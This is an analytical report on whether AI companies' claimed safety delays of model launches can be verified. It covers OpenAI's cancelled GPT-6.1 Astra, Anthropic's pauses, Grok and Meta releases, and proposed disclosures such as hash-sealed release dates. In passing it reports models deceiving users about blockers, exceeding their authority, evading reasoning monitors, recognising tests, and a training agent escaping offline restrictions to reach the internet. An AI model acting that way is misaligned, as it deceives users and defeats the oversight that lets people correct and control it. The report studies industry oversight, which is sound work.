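Reporters variously called the change to GPT-6.1 Astra's release a pause, a delay and a cancellation. That version never came out, so "cancellation" is the right word for it. OpenAI said it would keep the same base model for later GPT-6 models, find the cause of the faults and use reinforcement learning to reward better behaviour, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. Customers waited until GPT-6.2 Astra arrived on 17 November, between 17 and 47 days late, depending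 on which day in October OpenAI had planned for the release.

OpenAI announced the cancellation one day before its developer conference, DevDay, and one day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump. A cynic could point out that this gave OpenAI an example of self-restraint just before it discussed oversight with the president. But developers were expecting news of Astra at the conference, and OpenAI gave up a product it could have shown them. If it had honestly decided against the model by 28 September, it would also have wanted to tell them before they arrived. The date of the failed tests would be more useful than the date of the announcement, because it would show whether OpenAI had known for long enough, such as a month, to choose when to announce the cancellation.

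### What OpenAI published, and what its successor's card reports

OpenAI disclosed the two areas, the direction of the change and the name of a responsible official. It did not publish test scores, the passing score, the test date or its Safety Advisory Group's recommendation. It has not published a system card for GPT-6.1 Astra, and California's law doesn't require one for a model that no customer has used.

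OpenAI has tests in these areas and publishes the results for models it releases. On 7 October, nine days after the cancellation, it published a card for updated versions of GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna with sections called "Obeying Restrictions" and "Blocker Deception" (a blocker is an obstacle to a programmer's work). On 26 October it published the *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) for GPT-6.1 Terra, another model in the cancelled model's series. That card has sections on whether the model respects warnings and avoids deceiving users. If OpenAI ran the same tests on GPT-6.1 Astra, it could release the scores without giving rivals or attackers much help.

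The card for GPT-6.2 Astra covers both areas, though it compares the model with GPT-6 Astra, not with the cancelled version. OpenAI found that the two models performed about equally well on most alignment evaluations, particularly those in which the model worked on tasks as an agent, where a tendency to exceed its authority would be most likely to show. GPT-6.2 Astra did worse at reporting obstacles, and OpenAI again gave "Blocker Deception" its own section in the card.

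Just any decline in honesty since GPT-6 Astra therefore can't be enough to stop a launch at OpenAI, and outsiders don't know how large the decline would have to be.

OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested, and in some tests was better at evading the monitors that read its reasoning. thezvi argues that evaluations become more misleading as models improve, so a similar score on scope means OpenAI is losing ground. If he is right, GPT-6.2 Astra might exceed its authority more often with customers than it did in the tests.

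### Who stopped GPT-6.1 Astra

Beaumont (2026) reports that OpenAI delayed its latest model over security concerns raised by its researchers. Mint attributes the findings to the safety team. That makes this the best public case of safety staff raising a specific objection to a flagship model that the company then dropped.

Neither report identifies anyone who wanted to launch anyway. OpenAI's leaders may have wanted to release the model in October and given way, or they may have agreed to cancel as soon as they read the results. The cancellation is evidence of a veto only if they gave way.

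OpenAI's training pause in September makes it harder to tell whether the launch would otherwise have gone ahead. By 25 September, three days before the cancellation, the company had stopped training, evaluating and running its most capable models with tools. Mint reports that GPT-6.1 Astra was not the model in the incident behind the pause, but the pause may still have covered it, since it was one of OpenAI's most capable models and was built mainly to use tools. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, so an October launch would still have been possible. But the interruption may have left too little time to fix the faults before the planned date, in which case the model's behaviour and the lost week both contributed to the cancellation.

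### The three claims in Amodei's November essay

Amodei's essay of 30 November describes three decisions at Anthropic. The company moved pre-training of its next model from November to January. It paused the general release of new frontier models, "pushing back some model launches", until it could improve its misuse classifiers. It also delayed full internal deployment of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

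Only the pause in general releases concerns launches, and several news reports obscured it. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) says that Anthropic is pausing the release of its latest model, giving researchers six more weeks to strengthen that model's safeguards. But the six weeks apply to the pre-training of the next model. Amodei gives no length for the pause in releases in the passage CyberScoop quotes.

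WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report, covers the training delay but not Anthropic's claim that it held back launches. Scripps News distinguishes the two in its text, but its headline mentions only the launches.

Amodei gave different reasons for the training delay and the release pause. He said that no specific security incident or concern had prompted the training delay, which was meant to hold the company to a higher standard. Anthropic paused the release because it had found that its classifiers were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require. A reader who confuses the two decisions could conclude that Anthropic postponed a finished model for six weeks without having found anything wrong with it.

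### What outsiders can check in each claim

Outsiders can check little about the training delay, but Anthropic's October filing mentions a delay to pre-training, so the company at least didn't invent the delay for the essay. According to Scripps News, Anthropic is using the time to move technical staff to safety work and to set up computers that better protect its models from theft. The evaluators it has embedded could confirm both. Asking them to do so would not be unusual, since METR has already interviewed Anthropic's staff and reviewed internal data for another study.

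The pause in releases should be easier to check because launches are public, but Amodei didn't name the models, give their planned release dates or say when the pause began. Meanwhile, Anthropic kept releasing models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 earlier in November, according to the Bulgarian news report *Страх от загуба на контрол*.

Those launches don't contradict him. Anthropic may have improved its classifiers and ended the pause before releasing Fable 5.2, or the pause may apply to a stronger model that the public has not heard of. The release dates don't show which explanation is right. Anthropic introduced Mythos 5 on 9 June, Mythos 5.1 on 1 September and Mythos 5.2 in November, so the first gap was 12 weeks and the second was between 9 and 13. The second gap could have included a pause of a few weeks or no pause at all.

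Anthropic could support the claim by publishing the success rate of the classifiers that fell short, as it did for Fable 5's new classifier, along with the required standard and the later result. Those figures would show that the company had found a shortfall and when it resolved it, but not who insisted on waiting. Amodei wrote "we", and as chief executive he could have ordered the pause himself.

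The claim about internal deployment has the least outside support. Amodei didn't name the model or say how long the restriction lasted. The restriction also doesn't meet the definition of a launch delay, because a company can limit its own staff's access to a model and still release it on time. Embedded evaluators could check Amodei's account against records of which employees had access and when.

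### Claude Mythos Preview

In April, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners and published a 244-page system card with it. NCT, an AI news site, reported that there were more than 40 partners.

As with GPT-2 in 2019, Anthropic announced the model and the restriction together, so there was no public launch date to miss. The safety reason is much better documented than for most delays, because Anthropic published evidence of the model's cyberattack abilities and gave the model to people who could test that evidence. If the abilities had been invented, security firms with access could have said so, although confidentiality agreements and a wish to keep their access might have discouraged them.

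It is harder to say whether safety was the deciding reason. A company would have restricted the model if it was worried about hackers, but it might also have done so because it had too few chips to serve millions of customers or wanted large businesses to value early access. Anthropic's decision to build stricter safeguards for Fable 5, which irritated some customers, fits the safety explanation better than the others, but it doesn't show that anyone at Anthropic had argued for selling Mythos to everybody in April.

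OpenAI used a similar restriction for GPT-6 Astra. After the attack on Hugging Face, it changed its launch strategy and opened the model's most advanced cybersecurity functions to a group of testers first (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model’s advanced cyber features*). Because the rest of the model went on general release, this part of the decision was a restriction, not a delay.

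Restrictions of this kind can also end quickly. In November OpenAI limited its most capable cybersecurity model to vetted security teams, and two weeks later it put models with comparable abilities on open sale, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Unlocks Cyber Power as Google Slashes AI Costs*. OpenAI still planned to limit the version of GPT-6.2 Astra that refuses fewer cybersecurity requests to a separately approved group. What ordinary customers can do with the model therefore depends on how well its refusals work, and OpenAI admitted that the model had become easier to jailbreak before it adjusted the refusals.

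### The training pauses of August and September

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks in August and also kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* on 31 August that it had paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments (simulated settings in which models practise tasks) for several weeks.

On 20 September, an agent that OpenAI was training got round a restriction meant to keep it offline and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, and the company stopped the run about two and a half hours later. It then paused training more widely and resumed only after cutting off the models' internet access, according to Bloomberg.

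These pauses are good evidence that both companies will interrupt expensive work for safety reasons. But they are not launch delays, because neither company has identified a launch date that changed because of a pause. OpenAI published the card for its updated Sol and Luna models six days after training resumed, so the September pause evidently didn't hold up everything it was about to release.

The pauses also responded to a different danger from the one a safety team weighs before a launch. Based on tests it ran afterwards, OpenAI believes the safeguards on its released products at the time would have prevented the Hugging Face attack, which happened during testing without those safeguards. Few executives would object to an engineer shutting down a training run because an agent has reached the internet, since that is an emergency. But the person who could order that shutdown may have no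 say in whether to postpone a finished model that customers are waiting for.

### Meta's Muse delay

In September 2026 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said safety and security concerns had delayed the company's Muse model, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*. Other reports gave the model's performance as the reason. Muse is a family of models, so the explanations may concern different launches.

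On 5 August, Meta disclosed that Muse had hacked another company during a cybersecurity test run by the security firm Irregular, according to KTVU. Meta said a misconfiguration had let the model reach the internet. The incident could be a reason for Meta's safety staff to examine the model more closely before its release, but it could equally be a reason only to fix the test.

Zuckerberg made the remark while suggesting that the industry didn't need a general slowdown, and Meta's voluntary delay was a convenient example for that argument. Google let Gemini 3.5 Pro be known as a disappointment and never claimed that safety was the cause. Zuckerberg's remark doesn't show whether Meta was more cautious than Google or just better at explaining itself.

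Meta could largely resolve whether safety or performance caused the delay by giving two dates. If the product team already considered the model ready when the safety results arrived, safety probably caused the delay. If the team was still trying to raise the model's coding or reasoning scores after the safety problem was fixed, performance probably did.

### Publicity, unfinished products and real restraint

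A sceptic can explain all of these announcements without a safety team having stopped anything. OpenAI cancelled a model that misreported its own work, and few customers would have wanted it. Anthropic's essay appeared 11 days after its shares began trading, and described costs that nobody outside the company could measure. Both companies were also asking for slower development and new rules, and voluntary restraint makes such requests look sincere.

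Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the essay, according to WPXI, but index funds had to buy them that day anyway, so the rise doesn't settle the argument. If caution does raise the share price, announcing it costs a company less than it seems to.

Defenders reply that the companies gave up revenue. Amodei calls the delays costly, and thezvi accepts that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing at a near-term cost, but adds that at other times it doesn't or has no real choice. Holding back a model costs a company sales only if it could have sold the model. An unfinished model earns nothing in October, even if the safety team approves it. Until outsiders know that the model was ready, the lost revenue is part of the claim and can't be used as evidence for it.

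A better argument is that Jain and Amodei attached their names to their accounts, so former colleagues could contradict them. Lawyers might also question them one day, although California's current suit against OpenAI is about the Hugging Face attack, not launches. Someone who said anonymously that a model was "held back for safety" would face none of these risks.

A company's safety explanation for a delay is most believable when it cites specific, unflattering findings. OpenAI said that its new flagship was more deceptive than the old one. Anthropic admitted that its classifiers weren't good enough, which is awkward for a company that sells itself on safety. A company looking for a respectable excuse would more naturally claim that its model was too powerful, which also advertises the model.

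Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 100 companies cancel a model and blame safety, and half are telling the truth. If 60% of the truthful companies and 20% of the others name an embarrassing fault, that makes 30 truthful companies and 10 others. An outsider should then be 75% confident that a company naming such a fault is telling the truth. If 20% of those 30 truthful companies and 40% of the 10 others then release a successor that is also worse than the older model on one of the same measures, that leaves six truthful companies and four others, and confidence in each falls to 60%.

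Those percentages are debatable, but the successor's results are clearly relevant. The most useful evidence about GPT-6.1 Astra would be its scores on scope and honesty beside those of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, with a pass mark that OpenAI had set before testing. If the cancelled model missed the mark and the other two met it, the sceptic's account would be hard to defend. If GPT-6.2 Astra also missed it, OpenAI would have to explain why it launched that model. For Anthropic, the equivalent evidence would be the names of the postponed models and the classifier results before and after the pause.

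Even a full set of scores would not show who prevailed, because that requires a record of disagreement, such as a message from a product executive asking to keep the October date. Neither company has published such a record. The table gives verdicts based on the evidence available now.

| Case | Planned launch date | Slip | Safety reason | Decisive safety judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Astra | October, known only from reports of the cancellation | Yes: cancelled, with a successor on 17 November | Well supported by a named official and specific findings, but no scores | Plausible, but no sign that anyone wanted to launch |
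| Anthropic's pause in general releases | None given | Claimed, with no models named | Specific, but no measurements | Not shown |
| Anthropic's pre-training delay | None; the date was for training | Training only, from November to January | A precaution, by Amodei's account | Not shown |
| Anthropic's limits on internal use | None; no launch involved | Internal use only | Continued testing and monitoring, by Amodei's account | Not shown |
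| Claude Mythos Preview | None given | Can't be measured; a similar public model came nine weeks later | Well documented | Not shown |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's training pauses | None tied to the pauses | Training only | Strong, especially for OpenAI in September | Not about a launch |
| Meta's Muse | Not established | Claimed by Zuckerberg | Disputed | Not shown |

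## Launches with no visible safety gate

OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all said in 2026 that they had held something back because of safety concerns. Companies have also released models without publishing evidence that a safety check could have stopped the release.

A safety gate is a check that a model must pass before release and could realistically fail. A launch has no visible gate if outsiders can find no sign of such a check, though the company may still have done one. For example, if a safety team tested a model for a month, nearly rejected it and published nothing, the launch would look the same to outsiders as one with no testing.

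### Signs of a missing gate

Outsiders can look for five signs:

- The company publishes no system card by launch day.
- It publishes no results from tests for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon.
- It names no outside evaluator that tested the model for danger before launch.
- It doesn't identify the person or committee that approved the launch.
- It announces the release date before testing has ended.

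These signs overlap because companies usually report test results and name their evaluators in the system card. Suppose 20 of 100 launches had no real check, and 18 of those 20 had no card. Suppose 20 of the 80 launches with a real check also had no card, because staff hadn't finished writing it. Then 18 of the 38 launches without a card, or about 47%, had no real check. Learning that the company also named no outside evaluator would hardly change that figure, since the name would have been in the missing card.

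Some of these signs are also common among careful companies. OpenAI's card for GPT-6.2 Astra, the November successor to GPT-6 Astra, attributes the danger ratings only to "we", and a company that announces a launch date early can still miss it. Conversely, a company can publish a long card on time for a model it would have launched whatever the tests found. A pass mark set before testing would be better evidence of a gate than the length of the card.

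### Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Grok 4

Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 and called it its most capable model yet. A spokesperson said on 2 April that Google had tested the model internally before release and that a safety report was "forthcoming". Google had published no system card by 9 April, according to *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025), and the card came out weeks after the launch. Google had given earlier Gemini models to the UK's AI Security Institute but didn't answer when asked whether British or American government testers had received this one.

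At the White House in July 2023, Google pledged to publish reports on all major public releases more powerful than the existing state of the art. The reports were to cover tests for dangerous abilities and the results of adversarial testing "to evaluate the model’s fitness for deployment". Google made similar promises under a G7 code that October and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Nolan and Kahn called the missing model card an apparent violation of these promises.

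The quoted White House wording sets no deadline, so Google could argue that a late report still kept the promise. But evidence that a model is fit for release doesn't help people much if they have already been using it for weeks. Google's explanation is compatible with a real gate, because the tests could have finished before the launch and only the write-up been late. Google could have supported this explanation by publishing the test dates.

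OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card and said the model didn't need one because it wasn't a frontier model. This is a better defence than Google's, since the White House pledge covered only models that went beyond the state of the art. Its weakness is that OpenAI classified its own model. If the Safety Advisory Group, which settles unclear cases, had ruled on GPT-4.1, OpenAI could have answered its critics by saying so.

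xAI unveiled Grok 4 in a livestream on the night of 9 July 2025, according to Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"* (2025). Eight days later there was still no safety report. xAI said it had evaluated the model internally but gave no details, as reported by Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is dated 20 August, 42 days after the launch.

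When xAI launched Grok 4 on 9 July 2025, it had not published a complete safety framework that outsiders could check the model against. It had published a draft in February, but Gallagher describes it as largely placeholders. xAI published a fuller version in August, six months after the deadline it had accepted in Seoul. The August model card reports on Grok 4 under the new framework, but outsiders can't tell which tests xAI had finished by the launch.

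After xAI set a limit of 50% on the MASK honesty test, it released Grok Code Fast 1 even though the model exceeded that limit. Grok 4.1 Thinking then scored 49%, Gallagher reports. xAI's engineers may have kept training the model until it passed, as a safety gate should make them do, or it may have scored just under the limit by chance.

### The 2026 launches of Grok, and Meta's Muse Spark

xAI now also trades as SpaceXAI. Its three flagship launches between July and September 2026 all came after California's SB 53 had begun to require a public report by launch day.

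| Sign | Grok 4.5 (8 July) | Grok 4.6 (12 August) | Grok 4.7 (21 September) |
|---|---|---|---|
| System card by launch day | No, the card is dated six days later | Dated launch day, though one news site reported that there was none | The launch post links to none |
| Results on dangerous abilities by launch day | Reportedly none, but the later card has them | Yes, if the card came out on its stated date | Refusal results only |
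| Outside safety evaluator | None named | Unnamed cybersecurity testers, and Scale AI for one set of refusals | None named |
| Who approved the launch | Not identified | Not identified | Not identified |
| Date announced before testing ended | Unknown | Unknown | Possibly |

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported the launch of Grok 4.5 on 8 July. The trade site Forkast complained in *SpaceXAI ships Grok 4.5* that the model came with no system card or safety tests. Addy Osmani, a software engineer, praised the model's coding and called it the first Grok he would consider close to the frontier, but he also wanted its safeguards and governance published.

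SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (14 July 2026) addresses part of the complaint. xAI tested the version it released, so the results apply to what customers use. With the safeguards off, Grok 4.5 reproduced 80.4% of the known software flaws in a hacking test, compared with 73.7% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It scored 65.5% on a test of practical virology. With the safeguards on, it complied with 7.8% of harmful requests in a separate hacking test. xAI says the card is mainly meant to describe what the model can do, and much of it compares Grok with rivals at coding and office work.

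xAI called the model's biology knowledge "sub-threshold" but didn't give the threshold in the card. It had also replaced its safety framework on 30 June, eight days before the launch, as the effective date on the new version from xAI (2026) shows. If testing was already under way, the company could have written the new rules knowing how Grok 4.5 had scored.

Grok 4.5 would probably have passed under xAI's previous framework. That framework, xAI (2025), allowed a launch only if the model answered fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry and lied less than half the time on MASK. Grok 4.5 refused 97.9% of dangerous biology questions and 96.7% of dangerous chemistry questions, and its dishonesty rate on MASK was 0.67%. The comparison isn't exact, because xAI had changed how it graded MASK and no longer counted answers in which the model was obviously playing a role.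 xAI may also have used different biology and chemistry questions.

xAI had relevant tests, and its model did well on them. But xAI described the honesty result as "a release indicator rather than a pass/fail result", so it is unclear what score, if any, would have stopped the launch.

Grok 4.6 came out on 12 August, the date on SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026). The next day, Forkast's *Grok 4.6 Matches GPT-5.6 Sol on Composite Intelligence* (2026) reported that xAI had again shipped a model without a card. Forkast may have missed the card, or xAI may have posted it later than the date on its cover. An archived copy of the company's website from 12 August would show which.

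The Grok 4.6 card is better than the one before it. xAI gave outside testers an unrestricted version and reports that they confirmed its own findings on hacking, but doesn't name them. It thanks 14 evaluation partners, but most of those with results in the card measured coding, engineering or office work. Scale AI also supplied the results on radiological and nuclear refusals.

Some safety results got worse between the two models. The share of attacks that succeeded in one jailbreak test rose from 1.5% to 3.9% with Grok 4.6, and the dishonesty rate rose from 0.67% to 1.90%. In another jailbreak test, the attack success rate fell from 0.73% to 0.04%. All of these rates are low, and launching was probably reasonable on these figures, but xAI didn't explain how it weighed the losses against the gains.

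Five days after the launch, xAI corrected the results for hacking requests, self-harm and honesty. Whoever approved the launch may have relied on the wrong figures. SpaceXAI had also reissued the earlier card on 20 July, lowering Grok 4.5's search score from 85.3% to 38.4%. The lower figure looks like a copying error because it matches the model's score on an unrelated database test. The Grok 4.6 card gives 85.3% again.

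Grok 4.7 has the least visible gate of the three, although it seems to be the biggest change. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026) announced a new, larger base model and "an entirely new safeguard stack", but gave safety only two paragraphs. It reported that the model let through 3.3% of risky hacking requests, which readers can't compare with Grok 4.6's rate because xAI used a newer version of the test. It gave no scores for hacking or biology with the safeguards off. xAI may have published a card on the separate site where it keeps them. If it published nothing else by launch day, it is hard to see how it met California's requirement.

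Grok 4.7 may also have been late. *Grok 4.7 Is Coming Soon* (Maren, 2026), a post for a company that sells access to AI models, described a ten-day countdown that began on 2 September and pointed to a release around the 12th. The model came out nine days after the 12th. If the countdown was xAI's own, the company set a release date before publishing any test results, then missed it. xAI could have been fixing the new safeguards or a bug in the coding tool. Its launch post doesn't mention a delay, so there is no claim to check about whether safety work caused one.

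By contrast, Meta reported the risk of its first Muse Spark model both before and after adding safeguards. Readers can see that the model failed one check and that the safeguards had to pass another, but they have to trust Meta that the second check was hard. The report doesn't cover the rest of the Muse family.

### Testing the companies' defences

Companies often argue that a minor update doesn't need a new review. This is sensible when the change is small, but companies can describe the same change as large or small. In the Grok 4.6 card, xAI called the model its most capable to date. SpaceXAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), a filing for the European Union, describes Grok 4.6 as a "fine-tuning of Grok 4.5". Both descriptions can be true, since further training can make an existing model much more capable. Grok 4.6 scored 90.1% on a test of hazardous cybersecurity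 knowledge, up from 83.2%. xAI didn't use the filing's description to avoid a review, but the case shows why an outsider should judge an update by the change in scores and ignore the label.

Reusing an old test is also different from reusing old results. For the *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), xAI tested the new model with the same set of harmful requests it had used on Grok 4. Google initially defended its February 2026 update to Deep Think with evaluations of the earlier model, which could not have detected new problems in the update, though Google later said it had run more evaluations.

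OpenAI has since weakened its case for skipping cards. In 2026 it published one for *GPT-5.5 Instant*, a lesser model in its range, and covered GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna in an appendix to the GPT-6 Astra card. Writing a short document that compares a model with its predecessor is evidently manageable.

Testing internally doesn't fulfil a promise to publish, though companies that say they tested often did. In Seoul, Google agreed to be open about how it did its safety evaluations, except where this would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit. Neither exception obviously covers the mere fact that a test took place on a given date. xAI promised less in its December 2025 framework, writing only that it "may publish" its benchmark results. Releasing a model card late would not have broken that promise, though it could still break the law.

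Other companies call an early release experimental, or let people use a model before announcing it. Google labelled the first version of Gemini 2.5 Pro experimental, but offered it to the public and claimed that the model led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". The White House pledge covered major public releases, and a release labelled experimental is still public.

xAI tested Grok 4.1 on live traffic for two weeks before announcing it, according to Investing.com's *Musk’s xAI launches Grok 4.1 AI model with sharper emotional intelligence* (2025). It dated the card 17 November, the day of the announcement, so the card looks punctual. Counted from the day the first users received the model, it was about two weeks late. Similarly, xAI opened Grok 4.20 to developers on 10 March 2026, according to AI CERTs' *AI Safety Lessons from xAI Grok 4.20 Factuality Push*, while xAI's *Grok 4.20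 Model Card* (2026) is dated 7 April. That would be a gap of four weeks, unless xAI had published an earlier edition.

Trials on live traffic can make a model safer, because real users find problems that testers miss. But if the trial is part of the safety check, the first users are testing the model before anyone has decided it is safe enough for them.

### Why open weights make a gate more important

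Nolan and Kahn report that Sandra Wachter, a professor at the Oxford Internet Institute, compared the release of Gemini 2.5 Pro to bringing a car or plane to market and looking into its safety later. The comparison is a little harsh on Google, because it runs Gemini on its own servers and could have changed or withdrawn the model. It fits better when a company publishes a model's weights for anyone to download.

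Anthropic could switch off Claude Fable 5 for every customer and bring it back with a new classifier. A company that has published a model's weights can't do this, because even if it stops offering the download, other people can keep running their copies on their own computers. Publishing a system card six weeks after such a launch can warn people about the danger, but the company still can't take the model back.

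Open weights also change which test results matter. xAI relies partly on filters around Grok 4.6 and on its instructions to the model. Someone with the weights could run the model without either, and could train it further to weaken its refusals. So for an open-weight model, the scores with safeguards off best reflect what the company has released. If Grok 4.6 were open-weight, its 79.7% score on reproducing known software flaws would matter more than its refusal rates.

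Some open-weight models are strong enough for this to matter. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, solved 69% of the tasks in a software engineering test, compared with 67% for Grok 4.6, according to xAI's own card. METR's December 2025 list of twelve developers with published safety frameworks did not include Moonshot, DeepSeek (which makes DeepSeek V4 Pro), or Mistral (which makes Mistral Large 4).

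Unless these companies have published a framework since, outsiders have no stated rule to compare their launches with. The lack of a framework is not evidence that they skipped safety tests, and they may have reported tests in the technical papers that accompany their models. So readers can't tell from the list alone whether DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K3 or Mistral Large 4 passed a safety gate.

There are two fair arguments for open weights, but neither justifies skipping a safety check before release. The first is that publishing a model lets independent researchers study it without the developer's permission, which outside evaluators of closed models often lack. The second is that holding back one model protects little if a comparable one is already available, as OpenAI found with GPT-2. A developer could still offer a new model on its own servers for a month, invite outsiders to attack it,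 and state in advance which findings would stop it from publishing the weights. If it then published them on schedule, outsiders would at least know what tests the model had to pass.

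## Disclosures that would make a veto claim credible

A developer that states in advance which findings would stop it from publishing a model's weights lets outsiders check later whether it kept its word. Companies that run their models on their own servers could make similar commitments about launches. No law requires them to publish who objected to a launch or what happened to the objection, but four voluntary steps would let outsiders test most of a veto claim. A company could file its planned release date with a third party, keep a dated record of the safety team's recommendation and the launch decision, publish yearly counts of its reviews by outcome, and let an outside evaluator state whether it delivered its results before the decision.

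### What each disclosure would prove

Filing a planned launch date in advance would let a company prove that the launch was later delayed, but not why. Most companies would want to keep the date secret until after the launch, because a public date would show rivals how long they had to respond, and investors might punish a missed one. The easiest way to game the system is to file a date the company knows it can't meet, then describe the delay as caution. Outsiders could catch this over time. If a company has missed each of its last five dates by about five weeks, a five-week delay on the sixth model needs no safety explanation.

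A dated record of the safety team's recommendation and the final decision would be evidence of why the decision was made and who prevailed. One page could list the model version tested, the recommendation, a short reason such as "biology tests unfinished", the name of the person who decided, and the dates. It should also include a statement from the product team, signed before it sees the safety recommendation, about whether the model is ready and whether the team wants to launch on the planned date. Without that statement, a record of a refusal can't show that the safety team prevailed over anyone who wanted to launch.

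This record would expose a company to more legal risk than a lodged date, because lawyers suing the company could demand it. Executives who already know that a model will be late could fake a veto by asking the safety team to file an objection. The product team's statement makes that harder, since a manager would have to sign a false claim that the model was ready.

Yearly counts are evidence that a team can delay launches, but they can't prove that it delayed any particular launch. The table shows what two invented companies might publish.

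| Reviews of flagship models in one year | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Approved without changes | 2 | 6 |
| Approved after changes, on the planned date | 2 | 0 |
| Delayed on the safety team's advice | 1 | 0 |
| Advice to delay overruled | 1 | 0 |

Company A's safety team evidently speaks up, and its advice sometimes changes what the company does. But executives once launched against its advice, which proves that the team has no veto. Company B's team may have a veto that it never needed, or it may have stopped objecting. A company that wants outsiders to believe in a veto therefore needs a record of several years in which its safety team refused some launches and was never overruled.

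Counts of reviews and refusals are easy to publish and easy to manipulate. A company could run 40 reviews of trivial updates to make one refusal look rare, or refuse minor models it did not want to sell. It could also settle every disagreement in an informal meeting before the official review, which would then record no objections. Counting only flagship models, and counting objections from the first written test result onwards, would prevent most of this manipulation.

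An evaluator's statement about timing can show that its results came too late to affect a launch decision, but can't prove that they influenced one made later. METR shared preliminary results on GPT-5 six days before the launch, but outsiders don't know whether OpenAI had already decided by then. They would know if the decision date had been published. A company could game this disclosure by committing to a launch early and holding a formal approval meeting after the results come in. OpenAI invited staff to the GPT-4o launch party before the preparedness team began its tests. The evaluator should therefore treat the first commitment that would have been hard to reverse, such as a public announcement or a promise to a customer, as the date of the decision.

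### Sealing a release date

A company can use a cryptographic hash to prove that it had set a date by a certain day without revealing the date. A hash is a calculation that turns any text into a short string of characters that serves as its fingerprint. The same text always gives the same fingerprint, and even a tiny change gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to work back from a fingerprint to the text, or to find two texts with the same fingerprint. For example, SHA-256, a widely used hash, turns "hello" into 64 characters beginning with 2cf24dba, and "Hello" into 64 characters beginning with 185f8db3.

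Suppose a company plans to launch Model X on 14 May 2027.

1. On 1 March it writes "We plan the general release of Model X on 14 May 2027" and adds a long string of random characters.
2. It runs the whole text through SHA-256 and sends the fingerprint to a third party, such as METR, which publishes the fingerprint and the day it arrived. The company keeps the text to itself.
3. On 20 April the safety team finds a problem in its biology tests and recommends a delay. The company seals the recommendation in the same way and sends off that fingerprint too.
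4. The company fixes the model and launches it on 20 June.
5. It then publishes both texts, including the random characters. Anyone can run them through SHA-256 on a laptop. If the results match the two fingerprints, the company must have written the texts by 1 March and 20 April.

Outsiders now know that the launch came 37 days late and that the safety team objected more than three weeks before the planned date, but they don't yet know whether the objection caused the delay.

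The random characters are necessary because a rival could otherwise guess the wording, calculate a fingerprint for each of the 365 possible dates in a year and see which one matched. They create far too many possibilities to try.

A dishonest company could send three fingerprints, for May, June and July, and later reveal whichever date made it look best. The third party should accept only one current date for each model, number every entry, and require the company to reveal every entry by a fixed deadline, including those for cancelled models. If the company says it has lost the random characters, outsiders should treat the entry as one it didn't want to reveal.

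Launch dates also move for reasons unrelated to safety. If a chip shortage on 5 April moves the launch to June, the company should lodge the new date that day, and outsiders should compare the launch with the last date lodged before the safety team objected. If the company later blamed its safety team for the delay, the lodged dates would show that the delay came before the objection. The company could still hide this by not lodging the new date, and only someone who can see the internal schedule would notice.

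Companies could seal the pass marks for their tests in the same way. OpenAI published limits for four biology tests of GPT-6 Astra, but outsiders can't tell whether it chose them before it saw the scores. A fingerprint of the limits, dated before the tests, would have shown that it did.

### What drug companies leave out

A company might offer to summarise its records instead of showing them to anyone. Drug regulation provides some evidence of how well that works. When the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) declines to approve a drug, it sends the manufacturer a letter listing its reasons. For years the FDA kept these letters confidential, so the public usually had to rely on the manufacturer's announcement.

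*Comparison of content of FDA letters not approving applications for new drugs and associated public announcements from sponsors* (Lurie, Chahal and colleagues, 2015) covers 61 letters sent between August 2008 and June 2013. The researchers could read the letters because the study came from within the FDA. They divided the letters into 687 statements and looked for a matching statement in each company's press release.

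The companies issued no press release for 11 of the 61 letters, and for another 13 the press release matched none of the FDA's statements. In those 24 cases (39%), the public learned none of the specific reasons from a press release. The companies disclosed 93 of the FDA's 687 statements (14%). The FDA asked for a new clinical trial of safety or effectiveness in 32 letters, and 19 companies mentioned this. It reported a higher death rate among patients who took the drug in seven letters, and one company's press release mentioned that.

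The 14% figure probably exaggerates the problem, because the study counted minor and major statements equally. A company that gave the main reason and left out nine minor ones would have scored 10% without misleading anybody. But some of the omissions were serious, including higher death rates and requests for new trials.

An AI company's account of its own safety review is harder to trust than these manufacturers' announcements were. The manufacturers knew that the FDA had the letter and could compare it with what they announced, and they still left out most of it. When an AI company explains a delay, usually no outsider has the document. The study is good evidence that companies' summaries are unreliable, but AI companies may be more likely to exaggerate than to omit, because they may gain by announcing a safety delay, while a drug company loses by announcing a refusal. The FDA has since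 started publishing the letters itself, beginning with more than 200 in July 2025.

### METR at Anthropic

If a company's own summary isn't enough, someone else has to see the records. METR has come closest to doing so at Anthropic. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR analysed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed employees from mid-August to late October 2026 to find out how much Anthropic's models were speeding up the company's own research.

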